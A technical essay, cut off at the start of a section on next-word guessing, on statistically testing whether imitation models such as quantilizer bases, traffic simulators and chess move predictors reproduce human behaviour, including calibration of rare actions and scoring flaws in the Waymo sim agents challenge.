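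The more basic difficulty is that nobody knows c. A designer who could write down the cost could subtract it from the utility instead. The tester therefore needs to check a whole class of functions that is likely to contain the cost, or something close to it. If the gap is at most α in size for every function in the class, then for any cost in the class

average cost under Q ≤ (average human cost + α) / θ.

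The bound also divides α by θ, so the gaps have to be much smaller than θ. If α and θ are both 0.01, this adds 1 to the bound, which makes it useless for costs between 0 and 1.

Checking many functions takes surprisingly little extra data. For functions with values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (which limits how far an average strays from its expected value) implies that with 100,000 responses, one measured gap is within 0.0043 of the true gap at those contexts with 95% confidence. For a million functions chosen in advance, all the measured gaps are within 0.0094 of their true values with the same confidence. Dividing this error by θ = 0.01 gives 0.94, but the errors are smaller for rare events. If each function is 1 in about 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, the million gaps are accurate to about 0.0017, or 0.17 after dividing by θ.

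However, a usable class has to leave out most functions. There are 2^100,000 ways to label each of the 100,000 contexts harmful or harmless, and for a class of that many functions the same inequality gives a margin of 0.59. The guarantee covers only cost functions that are in the class or close to one that is.

### Multiaccuracy

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have studied this problem because a predictor can do well on average and badly for a particular group. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) cites a study of commercial systems that identified gender from photographs. The systems were right about 90% of the time overall, but their accuracy differed by as much as 34 percentage points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Testing each listed group separately can miss a problem in a combination of groups, or in a group nobody listed.

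Multiaccuracy, which Kim and colleagues credit to earlier work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, requires small errors for every function in a chosen class C. Let y be 1 if the person took action a and 0 otherwise. The imitator is multiaccurate for that action, with tolerance α, if every function h in C satisfies

average of h(x) × [m(a|x) − y] ≤ α.

If h is 1 for contexts in some group and 0 elsewhere, this condition means that the imitator doesn't overestimate the action in that group by more than α, averaged over all contexts. Including −h in the class limits underestimates in the same way. The corresponding test function f is h(x) when the person takes action a and zero otherwise.

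*Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends the definition beyond yes-or-no outcomes by replacing y with any chosen statistic of the outcome, such as the length of a reply or whether it contains an apology. The corresponding test functions multiply a statistic of the action by a function of the context. For example, multiplying "the user agrees to a deletion" by "the file is the only copy" would count the ruinous replies from the thesis example and ignore the harmless ones.

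Kim and colleagues train a learning algorithm, the auditor, to predict the error m(a|x) − y from the context, so the tester doesn't have to list the functions in C. If the auditor's predictions correlate with the errors on new data, they give a test function that the imitator fails. Kim and colleagues used standard methods such as ridge regression and decision trees as auditors in their experiments. In the example with two halves, a decision tree given the feature would quickly learn that the imitator's prediction is too low in one half and too high in the other.

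A failed test also shows how to improve the imitator. Kim and colleagues' algorithm lowers the predictions where the auditor predicts they are too high and raises them where it predicts they are too low, then runs the auditor again on fresh data. If the data were reused, a flexible auditor would start to fit noise. The algorithm stops when the auditor can't find an error larger than α. This improved accuracy for minority groups even when the algorithm wasn't given group membership, as long as other features of the data correlated with it.

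Passing such an audit gives little evidence about structure outside its class of tests. Multiaccuracy can be weak even within that class. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) constructs a predictor that passes every test in its class exactly, but no transformation of its output correlates with the true outcome probabilities, even though one simple function in the class has a correlation of 1/2 with them. Calibration rules this out, because when a calibrated predictor gives higher probabilities, the event is more common.

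### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define a broader requirement based on what an observer can detect. In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patient files in which the outcomes are either real or drawn at random according to the program's predictions. The program passes if the board can't tell the two kinds of file apart.

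A distinguisher is a test function that reads a context and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers if, for each one, its probabilities of returning 1 on a real record and on a record with a predicted outcome differ by at most ε. This difference is the gap for that test function. The paper treats yes-or-no outcomes, but the authors note that the definition extends to others.

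Dwork and colleagues describe four versions, which give the distinguisher increasing access to the predictor. In the first, it sees only the context and outcome, which is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy. In the second, it also sees the predicted probability for that context, so the predictor must be calibrated within many groups. In the third, it can also ask for predictions in other contexts, and in the fourth, it can read the predictor's code. Anyone who can query an imitator freely has at least the third kind of access. Dwork and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, that this allows much stronger tests than the second kind.

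Examining many records together, as Aliakbarpour and Silwal do when they count matching replies, can improve a test by only a limited amount when the distinguisher has the third kind of access and some sample data. If no test of a single record has an advantage above ε/r, then no comparable test of r records together has an advantage above ε.

A predictor can pass all these tests and still be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues describe a setting where the true probability is 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest, and no efficient computation can distinguish the two halves. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to every case then passes every efficient test, though it is always off by 1/2. This is the concentrated case with even odds, except that the special contexts can follow a pattern, and the faulty imitator still passes if that pattern is too hard to compute.

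They also prove that for the first two versions, a predictor that passes always exists and need not be very large. Its size depends on the complexity of the tests and on ε, but not on how complicated nature is. An imitator of moderate size can therefore pass a demanding set of these tests even if human behavior is far more complicated than the model, so passing them is no evidence that the model has captured that complexity.

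If the class contained every function with values between 0 and 1, small gaps would force m to be close to p in nearly every context, but no tester can check that class from one response per context. Some of the unknown harms that matter for a quantilizer are probably simple enough to be in a class that can be checked. A test function can use the text of a conversation to recognize an insult or an instruction to delete files, and a language model could compute much subtler functions, such as whether a reply would mislead a customer.

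Other harms depend on facts that the chat log leaves out. A user who agrees to delete a file may know of a backup on another computer that nobody mentioned to the chatbot. That backup affects both how much harm the deletion does and whether the user agrees to it. A test function computed from the chat log can't separate users who have a backup from those who don't.

### Contexts that people did not visit

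Every average so far is over contexts that came up when people were choosing the actions. An agent that acts differently will reach other contexts, where an imitator that passes every test on human conversations may be wrong. Kim and colleagues' definition has the same limitation, because it averages over whatever distribution the validation data come from.

With a quantilizer, the shift can be large even though each choice stays close to the imitator's, because the factor of 1/θ compounds. If everyone else responds to the same history in the same way, then after T choices the quantilizer can reach a particular history up to (1/θ)^T times as often as the imitator would. With θ = 0.1 and five choices, that factor is 100,000. A kind of conversation that the imitator would produce once in 100,000 attempts could become the quantilizer's usual one. If it is equally rare among people, a dataset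 of 100,000 human conversations would contain about one example.

The same problem appears when developers train assistants on simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* treats the user as the part of the environment that determines what the assistant sees next. In a study with 283 participants, an assistant trained with a language model playing the user won only 51% of comparisons against the same assistant before training. One trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat won 58%. The researchers think the first assistant did worse because the role-playing model was too predictable and led it into a narrow set of conversations, unlike those it would have with real users.

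Meshi and colleagues tested whether simulators behave realistically in unfamiliar contexts. Their participants used either a helpful shopping assistant or one designed to misread requests and focus on trivial details. Simulators trained only on conversations with the helpful assistant then talked to the bad one. They expressed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as real users did, and they adapted more realistically than a simulator that relied on instructions alone. This is encouraging, but the study tested only one kind of bad assistant and again compared pooled behavior.

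A tester could instead collect human responses in the contexts that the agent reaches. The quantilizer would act for a while in a setting where mistakes are harmless, and at a randomly chosen point a person would take over and choose the next action. One response per context is enough for the test functions above. However, the results would apply only to that quantilizer, because changing θ or the utility function would lead it to different contexts and require new responses.

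## Traffic simulators: scoring many simulated futures against one recorded future

Developers of self-driving cars test their software among simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who should react to the car as real people would. The most widely used test of these simulators compares each human response with simulated responses to the same context. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition for such simulators, which the self-driving car company Waymo opened in 2023.

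Each of the 44,920 test scenarios starts with a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement. The simulator generates 32 eight-second continuations of the scene, moving up to 128 road users ten times a second. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page points out that people might do different things from the same starting position, but the recording contains only one future for each scenario.

### From 32 futures to one score

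The score measures how probable the recorded future is under the simulator's distribution. A future consists of the positions of many road users at 80 moments, so none of the 32 simulated futures will match the recorded one exactly. Montali and colleagues therefore reduce each future to nine features. Four describe movement (speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision happens), and two describe position on the map (distance to the road edge, and whether the road user leaves the road).

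To score a car's speed, the organizers' program sorts the car's speeds at all 80 moments of all 32 simulated futures, 2,560 values in total, into a histogram. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of bins as 20. Each recorded speed receives the share of simulated speeds that fall in its bin, and the geometric mean of these shares is the likelihood for speed. If half of the real car's recorded speeds fall in a bin with 40% of the simulated speeds and half in a bin with 10%, the likelihood is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2.

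The histogram ignores when each speed occurred. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver who brakes a second later than the real one can still score well.

For collisions and road departures, each simulated future counts as a yes or no. If a car collides in 4 of the 32 simulated futures and the real car did not collide, the likelihood of the real outcome is 28/32, or 0.875. The scenario's score is a weighted average of the features' likelihoods, and the simulator's realism score is the average over scenarios. In 2023, collisions and road departures each had twice the weight of any other feature. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, gives their more recent weights as 25% each, or half of the total.

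Some earlier evaluations compared speeds over a whole dataset, much as the chatbot evaluations pooled conversations. Montali and colleagues found that such comparisons had limited sensitivity. A simulator could produce the right mix of speeds overall while its cars stopped at green lights and drove through red ones. Scoring each scene separately would penalize this simulator, because it gives a low probability to cars standing still at red lights, which is what the real cars did.

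### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The table shows some results under the 2023 rules, including a December 2023 correction to the collision and road-departure calculations.

| Simulated futures | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.155 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 |
| A prediction model's most likely future, repeated 32 times | 0.575 |
| MVTE, the winning entry | 0.645 |
| The recorded future, repeated 32 times | 0.722 |

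The prediction model scored 11% higher when its 32 futures differed from one another, so the score rewards simulators that allow for several things a driver might do.

In March 2024 Waymo introduced smoother estimates of speed and acceleration, and in 2025 it added a feature that measures red-light running. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so MVTE's score of 0.747, which Ahmadi and colleagues list using the 2025 weights, can be compared only with other scores that use those weights. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

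The top three simulators in that table score 0.7867, 0.7861 and 0.7856. Standard errors are about 0.0003, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The top scorer, RLFTSim, is Ahmadi and colleagues' own simulator. They trained it on the metric by rewarding each simulated future for its contribution to the score. They caution that scores may be leveling off partly because of flaws in the metric, and not because simulators have become nearly realistic.

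### The unknown best score

Suppose the score were simply the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gives to the recorded future. That would be a proper score, meaning that no simulator can do better on average than one that uses people's true probabilities. Over many scenarios, its average would approach

−(randomness of people's behavior) − (KL divergence between people and simulator).

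The first term is the average surprise that would remain even with a perfect simulator. The second is the simulator's divergence from people, which is zero only for a perfect simulator. Since the first term is the same for every simulator, a higher score means a smaller divergence, so the score ranks simulators correctly given enough scenarios.

However, a tester would have to know the first term to find out how close the best simulator is to people. For example, the 1%-everywhere imitator's average loss of 0.056 nats is the best possible in the uniform case but not in the concentrated case. Measuring the randomness directly requires observing several people in the same situation, which is much easier to arrange when people are guessing the next word of a text than in traffic.

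Montali and colleagues treat the recorded future's score, 0.722, as a practical upper bound. *Supplementary Material for RLFTSim* (Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recorded future scores 0.829 under the 2025 version of the scoring, compared with 0.782 for RLFTSim on validation data. The recorded future scores below 1 because the histogram covers all eight seconds, so the speeds of a car that accelerates fall into several bins.

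Where half of all drivers turn left and half go straight, a perfect simulator would make each choice half the time, while a copy of the recorded future always repeats the recorded driver's choice. A perfect simulator would therefore score less than the copy's 0.829, but nobody knows how much less.

*ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave existing simulators hints taken from the recorded future, such as a sketch of a car's path or a verbal description of its movement. This raised the realism score by 0.02 to 0.03, about half of the 0.047 gap between RLFTSim and the recorded future. Much of that gap may therefore come from not knowing where drivers intended to go. The comparison is loose, because the experiment used simulators other than RLFTSim and the hints came with additional training.

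The bottom of the scale is also far from zero. On its larger test set, PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, a faster version of the scoring code, gives random movement 0.497 and the recorded future 0.833. Simulated drivers that knew their destinations and had learned by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.737, even though their positions were off by 9 meters on average. That score is 71% of the way from random movement to the recorded future. A simulator trained on human driving scored 0.795 and was off by 3 meters.

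### Rare actions in 32 futures

If a simulator gives an action a 1% probability, there is about a 72% chance (0.99^32) that none of the 32 futures will include it. If the real driver then takes that action, the estimated likelihood is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Montali and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.1 to the count in every bin.

For a yes-or-no feature, an action that never appears in the 32 futures gets a probability of 0.1/32.2, or 0.3%. An action that appears once gets 1.1/32.2, or 3.4%, so no count gives a probability of 1%. The score also barely separates simulators that differ greatly on rare actions. A simulator that takes an action with a probability of 0.1% will omit it from all 32 futures 97% of the time, and a simulator that never takes the action will always omit it, so both usually receive the same 0.3%.

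This limit comes from the number of simulated futures, so it is fairly easy to remove by running more. An action with a 1% probability would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 simulated futures. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900. Some simulators could also report their probabilities directly, but others can't, so the challenge collects only samples.

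The second problem, which even unlimited simulated futures would not fix, is that the challenge's score is not a proper score. The challenge takes logarithms within a scenario but converts back to likelihoods before averaging over scenarios. Suppose each scenario has one scored driver, who collides with probability 1%. A simulator with the correct rate has an expected collision likelihood of 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802. One whose drivers never collide has an expected likelihood of 0.99, because it gets 1 in the 99% of scenarios without a collision and 0 in the rest. The collision likelihood has a weight of 25% in the realism score, so leaving out collisions adds about 0.0025 to that score, more than twice the gap between first and third place on Ahmadi and colleagues' list.

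The effect is weaker in scenarios with several scored road users, because the formula takes a geometric mean over them. With eight road users who behave independently, the simulator would score best with a collision rate of about 0.5%, still only half the true rate.

For a quantilizer, leaving out a rare human action is safer than overestimating an action's probability, because K depends on the overestimated actions. Leaving out rare actions is the worse error when testing a self-driving car, because the simulation then does not expose the car to the careless drivers it needs to handle.

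### Combinations that separate features miss

Suppose half the drivers at a junction turn slowly and the other half go straight at high speed. A simulator whose drivers turn fast and go straight slowly could have the same histograms of speed and turning rate as a correct simulator, and would then get the same score on both features.

Speed histograms can also miss errors in timing. If a real car waits four seconds at a red light and then drives for four seconds, while a simulated car drives through the red light and then stops, their speed histograms can be identical. The red-light feature added in 2025 detects this mistake, and the distance to the road edge may reveal some of the fast turns, but each feature, like a test function, detects only certain kinds of error.

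A joint histogram of several features would detect wrong combinations, but it would need far more data. With 20 bins for each of the four movement features, it would have 160,000 cells, but the 32 futures supply only 2,560 values per road user.

### Disputes over collisions and missing context

Cornelisse took the recorded futures from 5,000 scenarios and removed every collision and road departure, leaving the rest unchanged. The edited recordings scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. In the original recordings, 4.2% of the trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% a road departure. Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labeling errors, since the data show ordinary driving. A quarter of the score depends on collisions, and a simulator loses nearly all of that quarter when the recording contains a false collision and none of the simulated futures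 contains one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked the validation scenarios by hand in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* and found a similar problem. In about 6% of them, noise in the sensor data made a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road, so safer simulators scored lower.

Montali and colleagues defend counting collisions on the grounds that the challenge measures resemblance to real traffic. Real drivers are sometimes distracted, and removing every collision from a simulator leaves out part of what people do. Cornelisse acknowledges that the designers never meant the score to judge how well a car drives. This is a good answer to the complaint that careful simulated drivers lose points, but it doesn't justify rewarding a simulator for reproducing labeling errors. Wang and colleagues report that the organizers had begun to recognize the problem and intended to revise the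 scoring.

Cornelisse also objects that the challenge compares each simulator with a single recorded future, although a driver could reasonably have done many other things. This wouldn't be a problem with a proper score, because a simulator would score best over many scenarios by giving each alternative its true probability. The objection is partly valid here because the challenge averages likelihoods instead of their logarithms, which favors the most common behavior.

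The recordings also leave out part of what people saw. Waymo's data come from sensors on one car, and a driver ahead may brake for an obstacle that those sensors can't detect. The recording then shows a stop for no apparent reason, and simulators learn to stop that way too. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to steer a simulator away from such behavior. Collisions fell by 31.2%, and realism scores stayed competitive.

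Whether that made the simulator more faithful to people depends on what counts as the context. In the sensor recordings, people sometimes stop for no visible reason, so if the context is only what the sensors recorded, an accurate simulator should do so equally often. But if the context includes everything the driver could see, the same stop on an empty road is a mistake.

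## Chess moves: calibration of rare choices

In chess, both players see the whole board, and online sites record every move along with the players' ratings and remaining time. Traffic recordings, by contrast, leave out part of what drivers see. Chess also provides exact repeats, because every game starts from the same position and popular openings take huge numbers of players through the same first few moves. The games then diverge, and most later positions appear in the data only once.

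Three imitators of human players learned from games on Lichess, a free chess website. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on 169 million games containing 9.1 billion positions. The model receives the current board and both players' ratings, and gives a probability to each possible move. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) trained Allie on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes words. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which receives the current board and the seven positions before it.

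Zhang and colleagues also built the usual test set. They set aside 18,000 games and removed the first ten moves of each (five by each player), because models can memorize them. They also removed moves made when a player had less than 30 seconds left. That left 884,049 positions. The standard score is the share of positions in which the imitator's most probable move is the one the person played. Maia-2 scores 52.0%, Allie 55.7% and Maia-3 57.1%.

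The newest results are slightly higher. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) added the players' clocks to the inputs of a model with Maia-3's design. On games from May 2026, filtered in nearly the same way, it matched 57.88% of moves, compared with 57.46% for Maia-3. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined a smaller version of Maia-3 with a chess engine's analysis and raised the match rate in blitz from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated above 3000.

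### What these scores leave out

Suppose people in some position choose among four moves with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. If an imitator ranks the first move highest, its top choice will match theirs 60% of the time, whether it gives the last move 0%, 1% or 10%. A move that people play 1% of the time almost never ranks first, so an imitator could give nearly all such moves the wrong probability without losing any accuracy.

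Some researchers also report the average probability that a model gave to the move the person played. This score can rank models differently from the top-move match rate. On 127,852 positions from slower games, Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, found that Allie's top move matched the person's 56.0% of the time, compared with 54.9% for their own model, UniMaia-Aux. But UniMaia-Aux gave the human moves an average probability of 44.3%, compared with Allie's 43.5%. This higher average doesn't show that UniMaia-Aux's probabilities are better calibrated, although Siu and Istead suggest that they are. In the four-move example, an imitator with exactly the right probabilities would average 46% on this score, while one that always played the first move would average 60%. The traffic challenge's averaged likelihoods have the same flaw.

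Perplexity doesn't have this flaw, but like training loss, it rises very little when a model puts a small probability on moves that nobody plays. Maia-2's perplexity is 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best of the older Maia models. Shifting 1% of Maia-2's probability in every position to a move that nobody plays would raise its perplexity only to about 4.11.

Tang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and an older model gave to blunders that people actually made, where a blunder lowers the player's expected win rate by at least 10%. Maia-2 usually gave these blunders higher probabilities. However, the comparison includes only positions in which the blunder happened, so an imitator could do well on it by overestimating the probability of blunders everywhere, including in positions where people avoid them.

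### Published evidence on calibration

No published evaluation of these models appears to compare the predicted and observed frequencies of rare moves. A plot in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) covers only the move each model rated most likely. For an older Maia model and versions of it adapted to single players, the predicted probability of that move was close to the rate at which people played it. Zhang and colleagues report good "skill calibration" for Allie, but they use the term to mean that Allie plays about as strongly as its opponents.

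Carlson reports that, among 1.56 million decisions by players rated above 2500, 62% were Maia-3's first choice, 18% its second, and 0.16% fell outside its top sixteen. Checking Maia-3's calibration on these rare moves also requires the average total probability it gave to all moves outside its top sixteen, which Carlson doesn't report. If that average were 0.5%, Maia-3 would be overestimating how often players choose these moves by a factor of about three.

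Published numbers allow a rough comparison for resignations, which are rare and occur in about 0.5% of Dziwniel and Lu's test positions. Their model predicted 44.9% of these resignations, and 29.2% of its predicted resignations were correct, so it predicted about 1.5 resignations for each real one. One likely reason is that training weighted each resignation 20 times as heavily as a decision to play on. With that weighting, the best output is about 9% when the true probability of resignation is 0.5%. A quantilizer that treated this output as a probability would have a K of about 18.

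Allie gives illegal moves a combined probability of about 0.2%. Lichess doesn't allow illegal moves, so K is infinite here too, but a few lines of code can remove them and rescale the remaining probabilities. Legal moves that no person would play are harder to handle, because no rulebook lists them.

### Calibration in groups

To check rare moves, a tester can start with a range of probabilities, say 0.5% to 1.5%. In each position, the tester adds up the imitator's probabilities for all the moves in that range, which gives the predicted probability that the player will choose one of them. The tester then adds these sums over all positions to get the predicted number of times people choose such a move, and compares it with the actual number. The same test can be repeated for other ranges.

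The same method works for any event that the tester can recognize, such as a blunder. It also works within groups of positions, which matters because errors in different groups can cancel. Here is an invented example for 20,000 positions in which the imitator gives a 1% probability to a blunder.

| Time left | Positions | Predicted blunders | Observed blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 15,000 | 150 | 105 |
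| Little | 5,000 | 50 | 95 |
| All positions | 20,000 | 200 | 200 |

Dziwniel and Lu found such a pattern when they trained a second model that was nearly identical but had no clock input. Its moves were worse than people's when players had plenty of time and better when they had little. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time, the model without clock input 9.5% and the model with it 11.4%. When the researchers changed the clock input to show plenty of time, the latter model's blunder rate in the same positions fell to 9.0%.

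This is the nearest thing to a published check on rare choices, and the result is encouraging for the clock-aware model. But 11.4% is a pooled rate, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The usual test set also leaves out moves made in time trouble, so it would have missed the clock-blind model's largest errors.

A tester would therefore want to group positions by the players' ratings, the time left and the phase of the game, as well as by predicted probability. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced together with multiaccuracy, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. As before, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For every group S and every range V of predicted probabilities, the average over all positions of

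[x is in S and m(a|x) is in V] × [y − m(a|x)]

must be at most α in size, where the first bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Each condition is a test function that also takes account of the imitator's own prediction.

Because α limits an average over all positions, it allows larger errors in small groups. If a share γ of the positions falls in a given group and range, the average error there can be as large as α/γ. With α = 0.0001 and γ = 0.001, this bound is 10 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for an action with a probability of 1%.

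Finer groups also contain fewer events. Ten probability ranges, thirteen rating bands, four levels of remaining time and three phases of the game make 1,560 cells. Dziwniel and Lu's test set of 1,485,359 moves would average about 950 positions per cell. For a 1% event, the predicted count per cell is then 9.5 with a standard deviation of about 3, so the observed count could easily differ from it by half through chance. Detecting a 10% error at three standard deviations requires a predicted count of about 900, or 90,000 positions per cell for a 1% event.

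With so many cells, some large differences will also occur by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a perfect imitator would fail the test in about 78 of the 1,560 cells. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the tester has to ignore differences smaller than about 4.2 standard deviations.

### Grouping loss

An imitator can be perfectly calibrated within each cell and still give the wrong probabilities for individual positions. Suppose a player can win a pawn at some risk in two equally common positions that the imitator can't distinguish. People take the pawn 90% of the time in the first position and 10% in the second, and the imitator predicts 50% for both. It is calibrated because people take the pawn half the time overall, but each prediction is off by 40 percentage points.

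The error that remains in a calibrated model because it gives one probability to contexts whose true probabilities differ is called grouping loss. It is easiest to see in the average squared difference between the outcome and the prediction, which splits into three parts:

average of (y − m)² = calibration error + grouping loss + randomness in people's choices.

In this example the total is 0.25 and the calibration error is zero. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same prediction, here 0.4² = 0.16. The remaining 0.09 is randomness (0.9 × 0.1). If people instead took the pawn half the time in both positions, the grouping loss would be zero and the randomness 0.25. With one response per position, the tester sees only the sum of the grouping loss and the randomness. Two responses per position would separate them, which is the idea behind second-order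 calibration.

A feature that partly separates the two kinds of position gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. Suppose half the cases have the feature, and people take the pawn in 70% of those and 30% of the rest. The grouping loss is then at least 0.2² = 0.04. The tester can raise this bound by finding better features, but no search for features can give an upper bound.

This makes it hard to say how much better chess imitators could become. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weaker players levels off at around 50% because those players choose inconsistently, and increasing model size did improve accuracy less for weaker players than for strong ones. However, part of the apparent randomness came from missing context. Giving a small version of Maia-3 the seven previous positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gains for weaker players.

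For a quantilizer, the dangerous grouping loss is the loss among rare moves. If people choose half the moves in a group 2% of the time and never choose the other half, as in the earlier coin example, a prediction of 1% for every move is perfectly calibrated, but K is infinite for the moves people never choose.

### Dependence within a game

The counts above need a margin of error, which is harder to calculate because positions from the same game are not independent. The test for chatbot users, which keeps the contexts and redraws the actions, avoided this problem by taking one context from each conversation. Taking one position from each chess game would leave only 18,000 of the 884,049 positions, because each game supplies about 49.

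Using all the positions makes that test's p-value inexact, because each move changes the next position. For example, if White captures a pawn with a knight and the imitator's redrawn move does not capture the pawn, the next recorded position still shows the knight on the pawn's square.

A running total avoids the difficulty. Let y_i be 1 if the player blunders at move i and 0 otherwise, and let m_i be the imitator's probability of a blunder given everything up to that point. The total is

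S = Σ (y_i − m_i).

If the imitator is right, the next term has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened so far. A running total with this property is called a martingale. Earlier moves can affect which positions come up and how likely a blunder is in them, but m_i already takes this into account. The products of different terms also average zero, because once the earlier surprise is known, the later one still has an expected value of zero. The variance of S is therefore the expected value of

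Σ m_i (1 − m_i),

just as for independent coin flips. Over many games, the tester can use the sum calculated from the recorded positions.

Suppose the imitator predicts 400 blunders of one kind, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for free, and people make 310. If the 400 come from 40,000 positions with a probability of 1% each, the variance is 396 and the standard deviation is 19.9. The shortfall of 90 is about 4.5 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The mix of probabilities hardly matters, because a position with blunder probability m adds m(1 − m) to the variance, which is never more than m, so the standard deviation can't exceed √400, or 20.

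The count also gives a lower limit on K. If m were at most K times p in every position, the predicted total of 400 would be at most K times the number of blunders expected from people. Allowing for chance, that number is unlikely to be above about 345, so K must be at least 400/345, or roughly 1.16. No such count can give an upper limit, since the overestimates may all be in a few positions.

The variance formula holds only if the imitator's probabilities are correct given the whole game so far, not just the current board. Suppose half of the players with a certain rating blunder on 2% of their moves and the other half on 6%, and an imitator that uses only the board predicts 4% for everyone. Its average is correct, but a player who has already blundered is more likely to be in the 6% group, and so to blunder again. Over 40 moves, this makes the standard deviation of the number of blunders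 about 19% higher than the formula gives. Maia-2 uses only the board and the ratings, so the formula would make its errors look more significant than they are.

The usual way to allow for such links between moves is to resample whole games, as Dziwniel and Lu do when comparing their model with Maia-3. Carlson resamples whole players, because the same people appear in many games and the ten most active players made 39% of the test decisions above a rating of 3000. Resampling by game or player gives a more reliable range for the average error, but it tests only whether that average is zero, not whether the imitator is right at every move.

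### Testing by betting

The figure of 4.5 standard deviations is valid only if the tester decided beforehand how many games to examine. A tester who looks at the results after every game and stops at the first difference beyond the 5% threshold would eventually reject even a perfect imitator. Testing by betting remains valid even if the tester checks the results at any time.

The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the imitator at odds set by the imitator's probabilities. Suppose the imitator gives a blunder a 1% probability and the tester thinks 0.8% is closer. A blunder then multiplies the tester's money by 0.8/1, or 0.8, and any other move multiplies it by 99.2/99, or about 1.002. If the imitator is right, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 1.00202 = 1, so the tester gains nothing on average, whatever happened earlier in the game.

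Under fair odds, the chance that one dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality). The tester can therefore reject the imitator at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches $20, or continue and reject it at the 1% level if the money reaches $100. These levels hold even if the tester checks the total after every move.

With 310 blunders in 40,000 positions, the dollar would grow to about $56,000. If the blunders came at a steady rate, the total would pass $20 after about 11,000 positions. A tester who had expected too many blunders and bet on 1.2% would have lost almost everything. Splitting the dollar evenly between the two bets would leave about $28,000.

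The tester can also change the bets based on anything that happened before the current move. A second model could look for positions where the imitator seems wrong, learn from each result and place larger bets as it improves. Large winnings are evidence against the imitator whatever the strategy. Failing to make money may only mean the bets were poor, and in the concentrated case with no pattern, no strategy could win reliably.

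### Openings as a check on the method

Opening positions recur across many games, so researchers can use them to measure how much a calibration test misses. Each of Allie's 91 million training games contains a response to the starting position. A first move that only 0.01% of players choose would appear about 9,100 times, enough to measure its frequency to within about 2% of its value. A fair test of Allie would need games from outside its training data, but these are plentiful, since Siu and Istead processed 5.2 billion Lichess games from 2013 to 2023.

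Repeated responses to the same position become scarce after a few moves. If players always chose evenly among three moves, 91 million games would provide about 1,500 responses to each position after ten moves, 510 after eleven and 170 after twelve. Each position would therefore have the 299 responses needed to test a 1% claim until around the eleventh move. The usual test set excludes the first ten moves, which removes most of the positions where a direct check is possible.

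A tester could first keep one randomly chosen response to each of these repeated positions, as if each position had occurred only once, and run the calibration test by groups. The tester could then restore the other responses and compare the imitator's probabilities with the actual move frequencies in each position. If moves with a predicted probability of 1% passed the calibration test but had actual frequencies ranging from 0.1% to 3%, the test would have missed a serious grouping loss.

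The result may not apply to later positions, because people often play openings from memory. Among the players rated above 2500 whom Carlson studied, 34.6% of test decisions in the first ten moves repeated a move the same player had made in the same position in the training data. After twenty moves, only 0.7% did. The spread of choices in an opening therefore partly reflects different players' habits, while later in the game people have to work out their moves.

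The imitators have also been trained on much more data from openings. Carlson notes that Maia-3 is relatively strongest in opening theory, and adding an engine's analysis reduced its average log loss there by only 0.24%, compared with 3% to 4% from the middle of the game onward. An imitator that got the rare moves wrong in openings would probably do no better later on, but getting them right in openings would be weaker evidence that it also does so later. The tester could check whether the grouping loss grows from the fifth move to the tenth as positions become rarer, but would have to assume that the trend continues after positions stop repeating.

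## Next-word guessing: asking many people the same question

Chess openings naturally give a tester many responses to the same context. In other domains, the tester has to collect them by showing one context to many people, which is called repeated elicitation. Psychologists have used this method since the 1950s to measure how predictable words are. They show people the beginning of a text and ask them to guess the next word. The context is the text so far and the action is a single word, so it is easy to count how many people chose the same action.

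### Forty guesses in each context

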